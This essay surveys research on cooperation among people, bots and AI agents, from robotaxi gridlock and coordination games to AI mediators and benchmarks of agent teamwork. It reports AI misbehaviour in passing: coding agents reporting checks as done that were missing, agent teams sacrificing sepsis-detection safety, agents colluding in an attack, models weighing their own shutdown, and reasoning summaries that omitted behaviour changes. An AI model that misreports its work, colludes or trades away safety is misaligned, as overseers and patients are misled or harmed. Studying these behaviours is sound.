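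Human drivers also jammed the streets that evening, and Waymo blames the dark traffic signals for most of the gridlock. It may be right, but human drivers hesitate for different reasons and for different lengths of time, whereas thousands of cars running the same program can all hesitate in the same conditions.

Waymo has since changed its software and its emergency procedures, and a California law now requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. But KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic on the Fourth of July until some of their batteries died. It also reports that a congressman has proposed a national hotline requirement and a way for officials to keep the cars out of emergency areas. Rules and procedures like these are institutions in the sense Dafoe and colleagues use, and the city needed them before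 the cars arrived in large numbers.

### Bots that make useful mistakes

A simple machine can help people coordinate if it is in the right place. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis showed this in 2017 with a game in which 20 players form a network. Each player picks one of three colours and sees only their neighbours' colours. The group succeeds if, within five minutes, no two neighbours have the same colour. Everyone wants the same result, so this is a coordination problem.

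It is difficult because a group can get stuck when nobody is making a mistake. Suppose four players stand in a line and have only two colours to choose from:

1. Their colours are red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash.
2. If the third player switches to red, she clashes with the fourth player instead. She is no better off, so she has no reason to switch. The same is true of the second player.
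3. If she switches anyway, by accident, the fourth player can now fix the new clash by switching to blue.
4. The line is red, blue, red, blue, and the group has succeeded.

Shirado and Christakis ran the game with 4,000 people in 230 groups. In most groups, bots took three of the 20 places. The bots chose whichever colour clashed with the fewest neighbours, except that some picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. When bots in well-connected positions picked at random 10 per cent of the time, the median time to a solution fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots that never picked at random got stuck along with everyone else, and bots that picked at random 30 per cent of the time created too many new clashes.

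The bots also changed how people played with each other, including those with no bot as a neighbour. The right amount of randomness depends on the situation. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, simulated similar games without people and found that the benefit of a random choice varied with the group and with the stage at which an agent made it.

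Random choices are much less useful when people gain by not cooperating. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested bots in such a situation, a public goods game played by 1,024 people in 64 networks. The successful bots intervened in people's choice of partners instead of just setting a good example. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent over the game, although it usually declines in such games. This works because free riders have something to lose if others can leave them. However, people outside a laboratory might not want to give a machine this influence over who has contact with whom.

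### Taking advantage of a polite machine

Bots can help people who all want to solve a puzzle, but people may cooperate less with a machine than with another person when they could gain by cheating. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with either another person or an AI agent. People expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person but were less likely to cooperate in return, so they were taking advantage of the machine rather than mistrusting it.

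Other studies find a similar drop. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* cites a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which people cooperated less when told that the other player was an agent. In a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. A designer could restore cooperation by hiding that the machine is a machine, but this would mean deceiving everyone who deals with it.

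In the largest recent test, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. People were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure whether ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did with a person.

The drop is not universal. Karpus and colleagues repeated two of their games in Japan and the United States, and reported in 2025 that people in Japan treated the machine much like a person, while Americans exploited it more. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* cites an earlier study in which bots achieved human-level cooperation with people in repeated games. The repetition may explain this result, because a bot that can retaliate in the next round is harder to exploit than one people meet only once.

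When a self-driving car always gives way, its passenger arrives late, so people who take advantage of the car are hurting someone. In a laboratory, by contrast, someone who cheats a machine may reasonably think that nobody gets hurt. If pedestrians and drivers learn that robotaxis always stop, the cars' owners will want to make them more assertive, and everyone could end up with worse traffic than if people had given way in return.

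Machines can also make people less honest with each other. In 13 studies published in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could instead give an AI system a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. This let them leave the lying to the machine without asking for it. Ana, who hid her free Tuesday in the scheduling poll, might find it even easier to tell an assistant to "get me a good slot".

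### When the car does the steering

Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Christakis published an experiment in 2023 on machines that assist people rather than replace them. They paired 300 people, and each person remotely drove a small robotic car towards their partner's. One driver had to give way to avoid a crash, but each did better if the other gave way. Pairs who met repeatedly could solve this fairly by taking turns.

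Drivers with automatic braking, which stopped the car before a crash, gave way more often. Those with automatic steering, which swerved for them, never developed the habit of taking turns, and each kept looking after their own interests even after the researchers switched the assistance off. Being able to send messages didn't help, because drivers with automatic steering rarely sent any.

The researchers' explanation is that automatic braking leaves drivers to decide whether to give way, while automatic steering takes that decision from them. A driver who swerves does the other a favour that the other can return, but when the car swerves by itself, there is no favour to return. The result comes from one experiment with toy-sized cars and no risk of injury, so we can't infer from it how much automatic steering affects drivers on real roads. But it identifies a loss of reciprocity that safety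 statistics would not measure.

Trivedi and colleagues raise a similar worry about skills. In their hypothetical example, radiologists who rely on AI lose the ability to catch the errors that the AI misses. People who rarely have to work out who goes first may also get worse at it, which would matter most when the system fails, as it did at San Francisco's dark junctions.

### A machine that drafts common ground

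Machines may help more as mediators than as players. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and fair discussion. It helps a small group write a statement on a divisive question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

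1. Each member of a group of about five writes down their opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that should do best. The members then rate and rank these themselves.
5. Each member writes a criticism of the winning draft.
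6. The system repeats the process with the criticisms added, and the members choose between the original and the revised statements.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Average agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process. The main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

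The preference was modest, at 56 to 44, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The machine's main advantage may be scale, since it can read hundreds of opinions in the time a person needs to read a few.

The voting rule compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats every other one always wins. If three of five members prefer draft X to all the others, X wins even if the other two hate it. The rule therefore does nothing to protect minorities. Their protection comes from the criticisms in step 5, and Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements incorporated dissenting views. When the study appeared, Melanie Garson, an expert on conflict resolution at University College London, raised the concern that some minorities may be too small to influence a statement that affects them more than anyone else. She also noted that participants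 had no chance to explain their feelings to one another and so develop empathy.

That second criticism is about the purpose of mediation. People in the experiment read a text, never met, and didn't have to give anything up. Agreeing on a statement about the voting age is different from agreeing on who will pay for something. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine also doesn't check whether people's opinions are based on facts.

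People may not want such help. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and reported in 2025 that respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement lasts only while those affected accept it as legitimate, so a better draft could produce a weaker agreement if people object to how it was written.

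### Letting AI design the sharing rule

AI can also help to change the rules that a mediator works within. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had an AI system design a rule for dividing the pot in a public goods game. The pot was multiplied by 1.6, as in the four-player game at the start, but one player received more coins than the rest.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 4 each and put in everything. The pot of 17 coins grows to 27.2. Three obvious rules divide it very differently:

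| Rule for sharing the pot | Rich player ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins given | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted under various rules. They then trained simulated players to imitate them, and used an AI to find, by trial and error, the rule that would win the most of the simulated players' votes. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the table. It resembled the last rule in the table but was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins.

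The vote is evidence that a machine can find a rule people like. But three of the four players were poor, so a rule that shifted money towards them had an advantage, and Koster and colleagues warn about a tyranny of the majority. The table also shows that under the third rule, the rich player ends with 8.9 coins after giving half and 8.8 after giving everything, but would have 10 by giving nothing, so she would rather not take part at all. The experiment didn't test this problem because players couldn't leave the game, whereas a rich country can leave a treaty.

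Koster and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a game in which players received resources from a common pool and decided how much to return. A rule trained to maximise the players' total return gave them generous amounts when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to people who kept too much. It produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard rules. The researchers then studied what it did and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which the players liked better. This is useful for designing real institutions, because a government can't easily defend a rule that nobody can explain.

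### From five strangers to 190 governments

Some of these methods are already in use outside the laboratory. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for their area's future and voted on each other's, and Google software sorted and summarised the results. During Libya's peace process, the United Nations used software to consult Libyans online, about 1,000 at a time. In both cases the software helped officials learn what the public thought, while people did the negotiating.

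In work closer to diplomacy, Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) used language models and repeated rounds of voting to help about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. They did this between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each statement. That is impressive during a war, but the participants already worked for peace, and they couldn't commit either side to anything.

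The participants in the Habermas Machine's experiments also had little reason to misstate their opinions, whereas a diplomat negotiating a treaty has reason to exaggerate his objections if he knows that a machine will revise the draft to accommodate them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which explained why no poll can fully prevent Ana's trick, applies here too, because the Habermas Machine uses people's rankings to choose among several drafts.

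Even a perfect mediator can't always prevent a war between rational states. In the earlier example, state A can demand 60 or 80 of a territory worth 100, and only state B knows whether a war would cost it 10 or 30. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cost is 30. Demanding 80 then gives A an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. A mediator offers to ask B about its costs in confidence and then propose a split that is certain to avoid war. The split has to be the same whatever B says, because otherwise B would give whichever answer got it more territory. And if a war would cost B only 10, B won't accept a split that gives A more than 60. So A can get at most 60 through the mediator but averages 64 by demanding 80, and it refuses the offer. A more intelligent mediator wouldn't change this as long as B's costs remain hidden.

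Machines could do more by making it harder to hide things. The WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system uses software to scan news and other public sources for signs of an outbreak. This weakens a government's reason to keep an outbreak quiet, because other countries may find out anyway, but it doesn't stop them from closing their borders once they do.

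## How well do present AI systems cooperate?

An AI agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the skill or because it lacks the disposition. For example, two agents trying to get the same program to work may overwrite each other's code because they coordinate badly, while an agent that understands a public goods game may still choose to keep its tokens. To tell these failures apart, an experimenter has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. In recent experiments, researchers have variously told agents to look after themselves, given them a shared job, or left the goal open.

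Two projects from 2024 came before most of this work. In GovSim, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had copies of a language model share a resource such as a fishing lake. All but the strongest models used it up, and even the best kept it from running out in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The Concordia contest, at that year's NeurIPS conference, placed agents in written stories where they had to bargain and plan with unfamiliar partners. Since then, some researchers have used small games in which they can calculate the best choice, and others have used real work such as programming.

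### Two programmers and one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents can work together. Each of their 652 tasks is to add two features to an open-source program. The features are compatible, but the code for them usually overlaps. In the paired version, each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the program. It can message its partner but can't see the partner's copy. Software then merges the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent writes both features.

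| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved as a pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Overall, the pairs solved 46 per cent fewer tasks than the single agents. Khatua and colleagues give the loss as 30 per cent in their abstract, about 50 per cent in the text, and 41 per cent in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. The counts in the table fit the two higher figures better. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

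Neither agent gains if its partner fails, so this is a coordination problem and the failures reflect a lack of skill. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but did about as well without them. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20 per cent of tasks with messages and 14 per cent without. After software resolved the conflicts between the two copies, both figures were 28 per cent. The messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not help them agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

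The researchers read 50 of the failures closely and sorted them by cause:

- In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged program did not contain it.
- In 26 per cent, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

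The agents broke their promises because they were unreliable, not because they gained anything by it, so this is not a commitment problem in the sense used so far. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training also plays a part. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't check, but an agent that can't see its partner's copy has to trust what its partner says is in it. This guess is reasonable, but they did not test it.

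The agents also could not see each other's unfinished code, as human programmers normally can. The experiment compared the pairs with a single agent, not with pairs of people under the same restriction. The models date from 2025, so the size of the loss may have changed. Some agents did cooperate well, usually by agreeing on exact boundaries. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the two copies clashed in 29 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 per cent otherwise. Agents that plan early may be better in other ways too, but the difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty.

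### When safety is nobody's job

Agents with a shared goal can also produce a working program that none of them would have accepted alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked five Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model worked both as a single agent and as a team of one manager and eight programmers.

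The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

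Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

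The transcripts suggest why teams did worse on the sepsis task. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for these three behaviours. They call this diffusion of responsibility. The agents resemble the students who shouted less loudly when they thought others were shouting too, except that the agents were not saving effort. Each had a module to write and kept to it, which is usually what an agent should do. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

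Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the safety gap between teams and a single agent. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and letting it change any file helped more. Combining this with a written safety specification worked best, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. These remedies are small institutions that are easy to set up. However, all the models came from one company, and programs with lower safety scores were also cheaper or got more views. The teams therefore made a different trade-off, and calling it a failure assumes that the single agent's choice was right.

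### Do reasoning models free ride?

In a public goods game, each player is tempted to keep their own tokens while sharing in what others contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Each group had a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the members. In one group, members could also use tokens from a separate allowance to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for.

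| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The models in the lower five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the four ordinary models (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini gave about 14 and 15), and some often free rode. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, although nobody had given it that goal. But its copies earned only about 40 tokens a round, while GPT-4o's copies earned 48. To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded,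 while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

These results are weaker evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each played only one game. Only o3-mini was tested with different amounts of reasoning, and it contributed more when it reasoned more.

The difference in cooperation between reasoning and ordinary models has largely disappeared in newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always defected when they played a game only once. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the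 time, though it mostly free-rode in the public goods game.

But Tewolde and colleagues had instructed every model to maximise its own points. An agent with that goal should defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so the newer models understood the game and did as they were told. In the 2025 finding, by contrast, some models adopted a selfish goal unprompted. We can infer little from Tewolde and colleagues' results about what the newer models would do without such an instruction.

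### A fair share, whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known risk that everyone loses everything.

If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units unless disaster strikes, in which case they lose everything. At a 10 per cent risk of disaster, players who contribute nothing keep 0.9 × 40 = 36 units on average, so the group should contribute nothing. At a 90 per cent risk they keep only 4 on average, so the group should meet the target. The two choices are equally good at a 50 per cent risk. In the original experiment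 with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. At zero risk a contribution is pure waste, and four of the five still contributed:

| Model | Units given at zero risk | The same, when told only its own payoff matters | Groups that reached the target (all risk levels) |
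|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Caution could explain why a player contributes when the risk is 10 per cent, but neither caution nor kindness explains contributing when nobody is in danger. The models seem to have split the cost out of habit. The original prompt encouraged this by saying that the group "must" reach its target. Neutral wording made little difference, but telling the models their goal did change their behaviour. Together with the defections in the previous experiment, this suggests that many current models contribute by default and stop when told to look after themselves.

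Even then, most models did not adjust their contributions to the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from giving little at a 10 per cent risk (7.7 units) to giving its full share at 90 per cent. Several models mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which plan had the higher payoff, but then contributed the same amount as before.

The success rates don't show two further failures of skill. Groups of Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but they went on contributing after the pool was full and ended with an average of 5 units each, when the best possible play would have left them with 25.5. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this collect 108 units and miss the target by 12, so they contribute nearly the full amount and may still lose everything.

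One such player can make a group fail if the group normally contributes just enough to reach its target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually contributed slightly more than needed, so they could still reach the target after the same replacement.

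The five models are the kind that companies might run in large numbers, not the most capable ones, and each played only ten games per condition. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted payments, but they can't explain the contributions made at zero risk.

### Which rules make selfish models cooperate?

If an instruction to be selfish is enough to end cooperation, the next thing to try is changing the rules so that selfish players do better by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, keeping the selfish instruction the same. They scored success from 0 per cent, what the players get if everyone defects, to 100 per cent, what they get if everyone cooperates.

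| Added to the game | Gain achieved | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past games | 32% | – |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's partners | 23% | – |
| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

The contract is easiest to follow in their Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting. So cooperation is better whatever the other player does.

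A mediator chooses on behalf of any player who asks it to, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. It might cooperate if both players hand over their decision, and defect if only one does. A player who hands over the decision then gets a payoff of 2 if the other does the same, and otherwise does no worse than by defecting. In the experiment, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players voted for it.

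In theory, repeated play should have worked equally well. For players to cooperate in this Prisoner's Dilemma, the chance of another round must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, and the researchers set it at 80 per cent. But some models defected in the first round, especially in the public goods game.

Reputation did worst. The models punished partners who had just defected, defecting against them 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. This gives an agent no reason to build a good reputation. More information about a partner's past made the results worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

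Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all four sets of rules, so a model that expects its partners to defect may be right to defect too. The experiment also leaves out much of the difficulty of cooperating, because the researchers enforced every contract and the mediator always kept to its plan. The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 per cent of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

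The last column of the table simulates users switching to models that score better. With the right rules, this competition favours cooperation, because models that can't cooperate lose users. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the shared target and found that the result depends on whom an agent competes with. Within a single group of six, whoever gives least always ends up with more than the others, even if the group fails. Competition within one group therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, and at a 90 per cent risk it lowered the success rate from 76 per cent, the rate for a model chosen at random, to 47 per cent. In a population of 30, a model that makes its groups fail also competes with members of successful groups, who end up with more. Competition then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave exactly its share, as long as the risk was at least moderate.

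### Concern for others or self-interest?

Researchers can't tell why an agent is generous from a record of its generous choices alone. After OpenAI's agents helped each other in an attack in July 2026, observers could not tell whether the agents had acted out of concern for one another or self-interest. To distinguish such explanations, Perrault and Wilder propose changing one feature of the situation at a time, choosing changes for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

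One way to test why an agent helps its partner is to tell it that future partners will see its decisions. An agent that helps for the sake of its reputation should then help more, while one that cares about its partner has no reason to change. Another way is to describe the partner differently, with no practical consequences. If the agent then treats the partner differently, self-interest can't be the reason. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the agent may care equally about the partner under both descriptions or not care at all.

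One experiment uses a fictional world where agents earn credits and pay 10 per round to keep running. The system shuts down any agent whose balance falls below zero. For example, an agent with 9 credits chooses between a job that pays it 1 credit and its partner nothing, and a job that pays it nothing and its partner 100. The second job would leave it at −1 after the fee, so the agent would have to accept being shut down to make its partner richer.

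Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued another agent's credits as highly as its own, and its choices changed little when they were made public, which suggests concern for others. The main exception was that it was more willing to see a partner shut down if that partner spent spare credits on video games. GPT-5.6 Sol offered its partners more when its decisions were public, so at least part of its generosity was aimed at building a reputation. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives.

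Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would get 10,000 credits, but almost never if a "fork" of itself would, even though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern for partners that seem close to the model. But "continuation" also suggests that the agent itself survives, so Sol may have accepted shutdown out of self-interest. The test works only if the two words mean the same thing to the model in practice, which is hard to be sure of. Perrault and Wilder recommend stating such assumptions and combining several tests that don't share them.

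The researchers also told the models that the evaluation would run many times and that each model would be scored on its average number of credits. Copies of a model could have raised that average by helping each other. Instead, Sol and GLM became less cooperative in almost every respect, even towards their own copies. Fable began to favour its own copies over other agents, which is closer to what the scoring rewards.

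The models' explanations of their behaviour were unreliable. Summaries of Sol's reasoning understated or omitted several of these changes in behaviour. GLM referred to being in a test or simulation in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses, and Sol in only 4 of 400, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Perrault and Wilder doubt that any single set of results will predict what these models do elsewhere, and offer the methods mainly for future models with more stable dispositions.

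### Do small games predict behaviour in real work?

Two of the models played the social dilemmas and also worked in pairs on code. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain in the games and Qwen3-30B achieved 58 per cent. On the programming tasks, Claude lost 45 per cent of its successes when it worked with a partner, and Qwen lost 27 per cent. Two models can't establish a pattern, and Qwen solved so few tasks alone that it had few successes to lose. But Claude's results show that a model can score well in the games and still do much worse at programming with a partner than alone.

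In a small game, the players know every option and what each is worth, so a model only has to choose. The coding agents failed most often by losing track of what their partner was doing, which is hard to do in a game with two moves. In the coding tasks, though, agents have nothing to gain by working against their partner. An agent that negotiates deliveries for a shop has to follow what the other side is doing and also has something to gain by misleading it. None of these experiments combines these two conditions in real work.

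Results in these games also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. At zero risk, Claude Haiku contributed about 18 units under neutral wording but almost nothing when the prompt included one sentence about payoffs. Whether Sol would accept a shutdown depended on a single word. A company's instructions to its agent will differ from these prompts, so a model's score in one game is weak evidence of how it will treat a customer or a competitor.

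Small games are better at exposing a missing skill, because they rule out most other explanations for failure. Tewolde and colleagues also had their models play a stag hunt, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the stag. If a model can't settle on the better plan when the whole problem fits in a four-cell table, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a long negotiation.

### Does greater capability bring more cooperation?

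More capable models are better at finding ways to cooperate that serve their existing goal. When a mediator was available in the social dilemmas, the four strongest entries achieved 76 to 87 per cent of the possible gain, while GPT-4o achieved 24 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that handing its decision to the mediator was the best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Without any such mechanism, the order was reversed, and GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. The stronger models exploited it, so it ended up worse off than if everyone had defected.

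In programming, better models solved more tasks both alone and in pairs, so a pair of GPT-5 agents still outperformed pairs of weaker ones. But the share of tasks that models lost by working together did not shrink with ability. MiniMax-M2, which came third when working alone, lost the most. The safety gap between teams and single agents also showed no clear trend with ability. The most capable Claude model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

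Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of capability, because companies also change many other things from one model to the next, including how they train it to treat people. Gemini 3 Flash offers a cleaner comparison, because Tewolde and colleagues tested it with reasoning on and off. For this model, at least, reasoning made no clear difference to cooperation. With a mediator, the model achieved 87 per cent of the possible gain with reasoning and 85 per cent without. With the same partner every round, the figures were 63 and 65 per cent. Reasoning did somewhat better only when partners changed and came with a record, at 28 against 20 per cent, and that difference was well within the margin of error.

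## Would capable, well-aligned systems cooperate without special effort?

The case for a separate field depends most on premise 4, that cooperative capabilities won't come as a by-product of other AI research. A strong argument against this premise is that most of the failures described so far involve a gain the parties missed, and a very capable system should be able to spot such a gain and propose a deal that secures it.

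The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this idea in 1960. Suppose a rancher's cattle do £100 of damage a year to a neighbour's crops, and a fence would cost £60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he builds the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay him to build it. The fence goes up either way, as long as making the deal costs less than the £40 it saves. Many such deals fail because it costs too much to find the other party, haggle and hire lawyers. AI agents might do all this for pennies. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create new problems such as congestion.

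Language models also learn from text written by people who mostly value fairness and disapprove of cheating. Many current models contribute to a shared pool without being told to. And if an agent keeps ruining deals, its users will presumably switch to a better one. So a system that is capable, does what its owner wants and has absorbed human norms may cooperate without any special effort from its developers.

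### Faithful agents with rival owners

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, intends. Even perfect alignment doesn't change what principals want from each other.

In the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Now each player acts through an agent whose goals exactly match its principal's. If the principals care only about their own points, both agents defect without either malfunctioning, and each principal gets 1 point instead of 3.

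Kinder principals help less than one might expect. Suppose each principal values a point for the other at *w* times a point of their own:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is better only if *w* is above 2/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better only if *w* is above 1/4.

If the principals value a stranger's gain at half their own, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so one may still exploit the other. Cooperation is the better choice regardless of what the other agent does only if the principals value a stranger's gain at more than two thirds of their own.

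Developers could instead remove the conflict of interest by aligning every system with everyone's welfare, but a shop that uses an agent to negotiate with a supplier wants the agent on its side, and would probably buy a different one if it wasn't. A more realistic compromise is to let agents bargain for their owners but train them never to lie to the other party or break a promise. Since a few companies make the most widely used models, such a rule could cover a large share of all deals. Training agents this way would still be a deliberate effort to build a cooperative capability, which is what premise 4 calls for. Norms that a model just picks up from text are less reliable, because an owner can override them. In the shared-pool experiment, most of the models that gave by default gave little once they were told in the prompt that only their own payoff mattered.

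Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" coordination problems. A vertical problem is between a principal and an agent, where the principal's wishes have priority. A horizontal problem is between several principals whose wishes all count. If a shop's agent overpays a supplier because it misunderstood its budget, the problem is vertical. If the shop's agent and the supplier's agent both understand their instructions but miss a deal that would have benefited both sides because they bluffed, the problem is horizontal.

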